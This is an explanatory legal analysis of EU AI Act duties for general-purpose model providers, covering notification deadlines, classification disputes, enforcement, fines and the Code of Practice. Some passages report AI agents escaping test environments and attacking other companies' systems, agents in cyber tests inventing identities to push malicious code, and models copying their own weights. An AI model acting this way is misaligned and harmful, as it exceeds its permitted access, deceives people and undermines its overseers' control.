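### Where to send it

Providers must submit notifications through the EU SEND platform, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which also offers technical guidance on using the platform. An authorised representative may submit the notification on the provider's behalf. The Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative before it releases the model, but the notification can be due months earlier. If the provider has not yet appointed one, it would have to submit the notification itself.

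The notification arrangements have changed since the duty took effect. SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, reposted the same Commission page as it stood in August 2025. That repost, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, directs providers to a dedicated AI Office email address, where the Office had "practical guidance for the notification available". A provider following the old instructions could send its notice to the wrong place.

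The Commission appears not to have published a form for the notification. Its page mentions a template and an "Explanatory Notice" next to the instructions for EU SEND, but these seem to be the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which providers use to publish a summary of their training data. Filling in that template would not satisfy Article 52.

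The page also refers to notifications under "Art 51(2) and 52(2)", although the duty to notify is in Article 52(1). Article 52(2) lets a provider dispute the classification. The reference to Article 52(2) is probably a mistake, and it is not good evidence that only providers with a dispute need to use the platform.

### One model, one notice

AI companies release new versions so often that a separate notice for each would soon overwhelm the AI Office. The Commission avoids this by defining a model very broadly. Under Section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and it remains the same model however the provider later changes it, before or after release.

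In effect, a provider sends one notice per large pre-training run. Suppose the company in the calendar releases its model on 1 September, a programming version in November and a much better reasoning version the following spring, all from the same pre-training run. Its March notice covers all three. If the company starts another large pre-training run in January, that counts as a new model, and the company must send a new notice if the planned total compute exceeds the threshold.

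The Commission originally considered a narrower rule. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office proposed to distinguish "distinct models" from "model versions". A provider that modified its own systemic-risk model would have created a distinct model if the change significantly altered the systemic risk. The AI Office would have presumed this if the change used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on its existing model would probably have had to notify the Commission of a new model. The final guidelines contain no such limit for a provider's own modifications.

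The rules therefore treat the same work differently depending on who does it. A third of the training compute of the model in the calendar is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the model, it does not have to notify the Commission again. If another company takes the weights and uses the same amount, it becomes a provider and must notify. This has some logic, because the Commission already knows about the first company and may never have heard of the second, but the model changes just as much in both cases.

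It also means the figure in a notice can go out of date. The company reports 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in March, and two years of further training might take the total to 8 × 10^25. The Commission requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date and to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life, but Section 2.3.2 contains no similar duty to update a notification. The guidelines provide for renotification only if the Commission has accepted a provider's case against classification and the facts later change.

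The Commission mentions distillation and the merging of weights among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a company trains from scratch to imitate a larger one would seem to be a new model, if that training counts as a large pre-training run. If the company instead starts from the larger model's weights and trims them, the small model looks more like a later stage of the original. For a merger of two models with separate pre-training runs, the guidelines explain how to add up the compute but not which model's lifecycle the result belongs to.

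The AI Office warned in the consultation that this part of its approach was "especially likely to change". It does not seem to have changed since July 2025. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. A July 2026 legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown refers to guidelines of 28 April 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text.

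### How a provider can miss the date

The two weeks can begin before a model is released. In its general FAQ, the European Commission describes the duty as one to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk". Counting from release is the easiest mistake to make, because under the Act's definitions a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and most product rules apply at that point. In the calendar above, a company that made this mistake would notify on 15 September, six months after the better-supported deadline and more than three months after its staff had begun using the model.

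A company can also miss the date by leaving the later stages of training out of its compute estimate. The borderline company in the previous section would not pass the threshold through pre-training alone. But if it planned its reinforcement learning and synthetic data from the start, its estimate before pre-training should have been 1.12 × 10^25, and the notice was due then. This error is easy to make when different teams run pre-training and post-training on separate budgets, because neither team's figure exceeds 10^25.

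If the company decided on the synthetic data only later, the two weeks would run from that decision. The same applies to any later increase in planned compute. If a company approves a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in March and extends it on 10 May to 1.2 × 10^25, it should notify by 24 May, even if the running total does not pass the threshold until June. A company therefore has to redo the estimate whenever it approves more compute, including after release.

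A provider may also train less than it planned after notifying. If the company in the calendar notified on 15 March and abandoned the run on 12 April, it would have used only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would never have met the condition, so it would not be a systemic-risk model despite the notice. The guidelines do not describe how to withdraw a notification, but it would be sensible to tell the AI Office what happened. A late notice breaches the Act, while an unnecessary one does little more than reveal the provider's plans to a regulator that must keep them confidential.

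The hardest change of plan to assess is a change in where the company will sell the model. Suppose it intended to release only in the United States and decided on 1 July to add the EU. The model's training compute passed 10^25 FLOP in April, but until July the company did not expect to become a provider under the Act. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify when the two weeks begin in this case. Counting from the decision would make the notice due on 15 July, which seems fair to a company whose plans really changed, but it would also give an undecided company a reason to delay its decision.

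## Disputing the classification, and failing to notify

A provider that considers its model harmless still has to notify the European Commission. Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk, but only "with its notification". On the Commission's reading, a provider that does not notify because it expects this argument to succeed breaches the Act.

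### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

Under the European Commission's current text of Article 52(2), a provider disputing the classification must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fall short, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

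It is less clear how much the provider has to show. Article 52(3) refers to a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which seems to require proof. In Section 2.3.3 of its guidelines, the European Commission instead asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. This test looks easier to meet, because a provider can cast doubt on a presumption without disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt has to be obvious. A provider with mixed evidence would probably lose under either wording.

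The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a model without them cannot pose such a risk, even if it has other faults. The provider should support this argument with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts of them. One way to forecast them is a scaling analysis, in which the provider trains several small models, measures how their scores improve with compute, and extrapolates to the large one.

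The Commission also strongly advises providers to send any other information that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques, the method of selecting data, the tools the model will use and the maximum length of its input. All this reveals far more about the model than an ordinary notice does.

The company also has to submit its argument against the classification with the notice. The two weeks can begin before training does, so a company that waited for real benchmark scores would miss the deadline. It could presumably send those scores later if the Commission was still deciding.

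A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines leave room for this argument, but not for the claim that the provider's safeguards make the model safe. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons, the Commission's view is that the model still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. If the refusals took the model out of the class, Article 55 would no longer require the company to maintain them or to check whether users had found a way around them. The company can still count the refusals towards its duty to reduce risk.

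Filtering the training data is harder to categorize because it is a safeguard that also changes what the model can do. A company might, for example, remove most of the advanced biology from its data so that the model never learns it. The Commission lists data curation among the information that may help a provider's case. But a model that was weak in biology and matched the best models at everything else would still look like one of the most advanced.

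### Why "most advanced" is a moving standard

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same, so over time more providers should be able to rebut the presumption that their models meet the standard.

A company might train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. In 2023, it would have struggled to argue that such a model was unremarkable, because GPT-4, one of that year's leading models, took less than twice as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5, from 2025, took more than five times as much compute as the company's model.

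This helps the company, because the Commission takes into account how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and 20% is not much. But the Commission also considers everything else that bears on the model's capabilities, including its benchmark scores. The company has a strong case if it trained the model in an ordinary way and the model scores about as well as leading models from two years earlier, but a weak one if, at the same compute, it distilled the model from a much larger one and the scores are close to the best available.

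The guidelines do not specify how far behind the most advanced models a model has to be. The Commission refers to models "amongst the most advanced", so the comparison is with a group, not just the best model, but it does not specify how large the group is or which benchmarks count. A model that matched the best at finding security flaws but was mediocre at everything else would be difficult to classify, because that one skill could be dangerous enough to pose a systemic risk.

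The Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If the company notifies in March, the Commission compares the model's forecast scores with those of models that exist in March, even if the company plans to release the model in September and stronger models will have appeared by then.

The rising standard may not help a provider whose model falls behind after it is classified. A model at the frontier in 2026 could be far behind it by 2029, but Article 52 gives its provider no express right to have the classification reviewed unless the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). Other providers could try sending a new notification with new arguments, though neither the Act nor the guidelines describe such a step.

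### What happens while the Commission decides

Presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. Suppose the company above uses the same 16,000 chips as in the earlier examples. Management approves the run on 1 March, and the company sends the Commission its notification and arguments on 15 March. Training starts on 1 April, passes 10^25 FLOP on 19 April and ends about three days later. The Commission decides on 30 June.

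The company has the duties of a systemic-risk provider from 19 April. They continue if the Commission rejects its arguments, and end on 30 June, when the Commission informs the company of its decision, if it accepts them. The company would presumably avoid the duties entirely only if the Commission accepted its arguments before 19 April.

This is hard on a provider that turns out to be right, since it has to start risk assessments it may never need. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If submitting arguments suspended the duties, a provider could submit weak ones and release its model before the Commission had ruled on them.

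Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

An acceptance is conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they will. If the company decided the following spring to use another 8 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 2.0 × 10^25 and the model might improve a lot. The company should notify the Commission when it learns that the change is coming, which could be well before the extra training is complete.

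The provider must also notify again if it learns that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This could easily happen with forecasts. If the provider predicted a score of 60% on an important benchmark and the finished model scored 85%, it would have to report this even if the forecast was honest. The Commission could then reverse its decision, or leave the acceptance in place and designate the model on other grounds.

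### Designating a model that nobody notified

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself under Article 52(1). Designation makes the model's status official, but the provider's duties start when the model meets the condition. A provider that went a year without notifying has therefore also missed its Article 55 duties for that year.

The other kind of designation, under Article 52(4), is based on the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, these cover a model's size, training data, benchmark results, degree of autonomy, tools and users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act.

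The Annex XIII route matters most for efficient models below the compute threshold. The provider of such a model may have done nothing wrong, so the duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

A "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel can prompt the Commission to designate a model under Annex XIII, but does not oblige it to. According to The Brussels Times, the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. Article 90(1) lets the panel alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risk. If the panel suspected only that a model had passed the compute threshold, the Commission could still follow this up on its own initiative.

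| What happened | When the duties begin | Later review under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notified and the Commission rejected its arguments | When the model met the condition | None specified |
| The provider failed to notify and the Commission designated the model | When the model met the condition | None specified |
| The Commission designated the model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | On request, after six months |

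A provider that asks for reassessment needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. It could presumably point out that newer models have surpassed its own, but it cannot simply repeat the arguments that failed the first time. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027, the provider could first ask on 1 August. If the Commission reassessed the model and upheld the designation on 1 November, the provider could ask again on 1 May 2028. The Commission must take a request into account but does not have to reassess the model.

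### How the Commission might discover a missing notice

The Commission knows which notices it has received, so it could compare them with public lists of large models such as Epoch AI's. This would take little work and should catch a missing notice for a well-known model far above the threshold. Near the threshold, outside estimates are too rough to prove a breach, though they can give the Commission good reason to ask the provider about the model. Outsiders also cannot estimate the compute of a model they have never heard of.

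Downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, have the right to complain under Article 89(2). The Commission has opened a reporting channel for them and a separate complaints tool for alleged infringements of the Act, according to The Brussels Times. Mondaq expects the downstream channel to become more important, because a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

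Complaints are a less promising way to catch missing notices. A customer can see that a model performs well or that its documentation is poor, but it usually cannot see the provider's chip logs. It also cannot tell whether the provider sent a notice, because notices are confidential. Once the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, a customer or rival could at least see that a model is missing from it.

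Whistleblowers could do much better, because an employee may know the actual compute, when management approved it and why nobody told the Commission. An employee can also report a model that the company has not announced. The Commission had launched a whistleblower tool by the end of July 2026, but it cannot count on receiving such reports. Few people at a company may know both the full compute count and whether the legal department sent a notice. Many of them work outside the EU, where EU whistleblower protection may do little for them.

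The most direct way for the Commission to find out is to demand the compute figure and the records behind it from the provider, and it can fine the provider for a false answer. This should produce better evidence than any outside estimate, but the Commission has to suspect the right company first. The figure would also still come from the company, and a company that had miscounted in good faith might repeat the mistake.

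The Commission also learns a good deal informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its Service Desk site, describes "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since August 2025. A company would find it hard to discuss its next model in these meetings without revealing the model's compute. Avoiding the meetings would reveal less, but may itself attract attention.

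A provider probably cannot hide a well-known model from the Commission for long. The duty to notify is much harder to enforce against a company that notifies late, counts its compute in its own favour, or has not told anyone that the model exists.

### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments since 2 August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. The AI Office prefers dialogue and plans to use the formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

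The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that the Commission can request the documentation that a provider has to keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

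If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model's compliance under Article 92, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel, but only for models already in the systemic-risk class. To evaluate a model whose status is in doubt, the AI Office would have to rely on the compliance ground, and so ask for information first.

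The European Commission set out what access it can request in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, and it can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with that provider or others over at least the previous 12 months.

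An evaluation can show whether a model is among the most advanced, which would help the Commission judge a provider's arguments or prepare an Annex XIII designation. It is less useful for proving that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission needs documents for that, because a finished model does not contain a record of its training compute.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. To impose these, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notice could count as the infringement but would not by itself establish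 a risk of serious damage, so the Commission could hardly block a release for late notification alone.

### The fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore:

- €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, since 3% of that is more than €15 million
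- €15 million for a provider with a turnover of €300 million, since 3% would be only €9 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, even for a start-up with no revenue. This may not deter a well-funded start-up much, since training a model at the compute threshold already costs tens of millions of euros.

A fine for a missing notice would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice. Filing an accurate notice three weeks late is a minor breach, while concealing a model for a year and neglecting its risks during that time would be much more serious.

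The infringement must also be intentional or negligent. A provider that documented a careful estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which turned out to be slightly too low, could argue that its failure to notify was neither. That would be harder to argue if the provider had left the compute for reinforcement learning out of the total because a different team had paid for it.

Giving the Commission false information about a missed notification can be more serious than missing it. Article 101 makes it a separate offence to ignore a request for information, answer it incorrectly, refuse access for an evaluation or disobey an order under Article 93. A provider that carelessly failed to notify and then gave a false compute figure would have infringed the Act twice.

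In section 5.3 of its guidelines, the Commission says it will fine providers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, when its power to fine began. A provider that should have notified in August 2025 and still had not done so a year later could therefore be fined. One that notified in, say, March 2026 was late, but the wording suggests that the Commission would not pursue the delay.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file, on stricter terms. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

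### The first requests for information

Mondaq's date of 29 August for the AI Office's first formal requests must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The most likely date is 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who was well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date may come from Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

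Accounts also differ on how many companies received each type of request. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that when the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, it gave "more than 30" as the total. Virkkunen later gave a breakdown that fits this total. She said in an interview, reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that the safety requests went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20. Mondaq probably mistook the total for the number of copyright requests.

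In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The requests followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. This suggests that the AI Office does look for companies that do not come forward, although a missing public summary is much easier to spot than a missing notification.

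The requests may have touched on classification, though no account describes them as an inquiry into missing notifications. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models also received extra questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must already have had a view on which companies have such models. Virkkunen's figure of about 10 is the best public indication of how many such companies there are, but it does not show how many of them had notified the Commission.

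According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception. The provider must supply the information and can be fined under Article 101 if it does not.

These requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not open one. As of early December 2026, no designation, ruling on a provider's arguments or fine under these rules appears to be public. The Commission may have made decisions under Article 52 without announcing them, since the article requires it to publish only the list of models.

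Further action will depend partly on staffing. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

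The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should let it rely less on providers' own benchmark results when it judges whether a model is among the most advanced, but they will not help it find a model that nobody has told it about.

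## What the Code of Practice asks for after notification

A company that signs the Code of Practice must still notify the Commission under Article 52, because the Code offers a way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which do not contain the duty to notify. When the first companies signed, Kroet (2025) reported that they still had to comply with the Act itself.

Signing the Code does not settle whether a company complies with Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises only that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of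 conformity", under which regulators assume that a provider following the Code complies with the Act, but this seems too generous.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures.

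### The Framework

The first document a signatory must produce is its Safety and Security Framework, a general account of how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The Framework must take into account models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells. Under Measure 1.1, the company must explain in the Framework when it will test its models during development and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

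The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. A Framework is confirmed once everyone who must approve it has done so. The company in the earlier calendar notifies on 15 March and releases its model on 1 September, so these deadlines fall on 12 April and 18 August. Because it must meet both, its Framework is due on 12 April, a week before the model passes 10^25 FLOP. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation, or by about 19 April.

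The four weeks run from the actual notification, not from the day it was due. A company that notified on 3 May, seven weeks late on the better reading of Article 52, would have until 31 May to confirm its Framework. A company that never notified would face only the August limit. Late notification therefore gives a company a slightly later deadline under the Code, though the company would still be in breach of the Act.

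The deadline matters most for a company's first systemic-risk model, because a company that already has a Framework can use it for the next model, with any changes that model needs. The company must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from a model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed.

The Framework must also set out who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this part of the Code because, according to the study, it most needs clarification. Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it independently. Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors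 risk cannot also run research or product development.

### Testing during development

Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess risk throughout a model's life. They run relatively light tests, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points" they choose. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute or a new group of users. If the company in the calendar tested its model after every 10^25 FLOP, the tests would fall around 19 April, 7 May and 25 May. The company could also make the start of staff use in June a trigger, but the Code does not require this.

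A full assessment is due before release. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

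The full assessment normally includes tests by independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks, so tests for a release on 1 September should start by about 4 August. If the company first had to find evaluators through a public call open for 20 business days, it would have to publish the call by about 7 July.

A company can do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It also does not need them for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed and reported to the AI Office. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison if there is no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart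 from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, so a developer at the frontier will rarely be able to use this second exemption.

Signatories must also protect the model's weights from theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. At a minimum, they must defend against about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also defend against threats from inside the company, including attempts by the model to copy its own weights elsewhere.

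### The rule on proceeding

Measure 4.2 comes closer than any other part of the Code to halting development. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which includes use by the signatory's own staff.

The company in the calendar therefore has to make this decision before its staff start using the model in June, as well as before release in September. The evidence it needs in June is less clear. Measure 4.1 bases the decision on an analysis of each risk, but Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment only before release. The company could argue that light tests are enough for internal use, which is reasonable for a chatbot that helps staff write emails but much less reasonable for an agent with access to the company's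 code and computing clusters.

Signatories write the acceptance criteria themselves. For each of the four risks, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that can help a trained biologist, and the next might cover models that can guide a beginner. Signatories must also allow a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

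If a risk is unacceptable, the company must deal with it before proceeding. The Code lists three steps in particular: keeping the model off the market (or restricting or withdrawing it), adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment. None expressly stops internal use, but the general rule covers it, so a company that kept a model off the market while its staff went on using it would have to explain why the risk was acceptable inside the company and not outside.

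Nothing in Measure 4.2 requires the AI Office to agree with the company's decision. The Office learns the reasons from the Model Report.

### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model, or several if the company cannot explain its work on one without the others. It must justify in detail the decision to proceed and give all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the safeguards and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

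The Code also requires a specification of how the company intends the model to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that some developers already write such specifications, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

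The company can refer in its Model Report to information it has already sent, so it need not repeat the compute estimate from its notification. Including the estimate in the Model Report would not replace the notification, because the report would reach the Commission months after the notification was due.

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, which in our example is 1 September. It can send the report that same day, which leaves the AI Office no time to read it before release. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

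The full report can also be up to 15 business days late, which would make it due around 22 September, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method that makes models much more capable. It can leave out the description of how the company uses the model.

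### Updates

A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The cause might be new abilities, access to new tools, a serious incident or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office gets access within five business days after the signatory confirms the update.

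The rule is stricter when the company itself changes the model and releases the change. The company must then complete the update and a new full assessment before release. The much better reasoning version that our company plans for the following spring would probably trigger this rule. The programming version planned for November might not, if it made little difference to the risks. If the company gave either version only to its staff, it would have a reasonable time after the change to complete both.

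Companies must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, so our company's first routine update is due by 1 March. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their reports.

With these deadlines added, the calendar looks like this:

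| Latest date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Notified the Commission |
| 12 April | Confirmed its Framework |
| 19 April | Given the AI Office access to the Framework |
| Before staff use begins in June | Decided that the risks of internal use are acceptable |
| Before release on 1 September | Completed the full risk assessment |
| 1 September | Given the AI Office access to the Model Report |
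| 22 September | Sent the full report, if it qualified for the delay |
| 1 March, the next year | Updated the Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| 1 September, the next year | Reassessed the Framework |

### Serious incidents

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. Under Measure 9.3, the time for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
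| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

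Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's life, including before release. If our company learns on 10 July that an agent run by its own researchers has broken into a supplier's network, it must report the incident by 15 July and send a follow-up by 12 August. If it resolves the incident on 20 August, the final report is due by 19 October. The first report would reach the AI Office almost seven weeks before the Model Report, and might be how the office first learns of the internal use.

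Near misses have no deadline of their own. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes a possible example. In July 2026, agents in cyber tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. A failed attack of this kind might not count as a serious breach, but a signatory would still have to consider it in its risk assessment and might have to update its Model Report.

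### What the reports would reveal about internal use

Measure 7.1 addresses internal use most directly. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Our company's report should therefore disclose that its staff have used the model since June, and whether they have used it to write training code for the next model or to grade that model's answers.

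But the measure does not require numbers. A company could truthfully write that its researchers use the model for coding and evaluation, whether staff ask it occasional questions or thousands of copies run experiments with little supervision. The AI Office would have to ask a further question to find out which.

The description can also arrive long after internal use began. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. With the same gap today, the AI Office could receive the report half a year after staff started using the model.

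Measure 7.3 requires the report to outline how the company plans to improve the model over the following six months, including any part that other AI models or systems will play. The report must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones. The AI Office might learn, for example, that an unreleased model will write training tasks for the released one. It would probably not learn how much of the research the unreleased model does or how closely people check its work. The plans are not binding, because the Code treats information about future development as subject to change.

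Appendix 1.3 lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk that signatories consider. This should lead companies to test their models for these capabilities, and they must include the results in the Model Report if the results help to explain a risk. The AI Office would learn from a high score that a model could do a researcher's work, but not whether the company has given it that work. A company might also use a low-scoring model heavily in its research under human supervision.

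The ability to automate research is only a possible source of risk, so a company has some freedom to decide that it does not matter for a given model. That decision would be hard to defend for a capable model, because every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, and the Code's description of that risk includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

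Pistillo separates the question of what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Code's measures on testing and proceeding address the first question, but the Code cannot decide the second. The deadlines for the Model Report depend on a release, so they would be hard to apply to an internal-only model even if the other commitments did bind.

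### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. The total of 22 signatories is lower than the 26 initial signatories Kroet reported in August 2025, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference.

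Many of the smaller signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter does not apply to them.

Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code as of January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of them was on the September list. If they provide systemic-risk models in the EU, they have the same Article 55 duties as other providers, but they must demonstrate compliance by other means. A sensible approach would be to explain, for each measure in the Code, what the company does instead. The Code's deadlines do not bind them, so the Commission cannot count on receiving a Framework four weeks after notification or a Model Report on the day of release, and may have to request the information.

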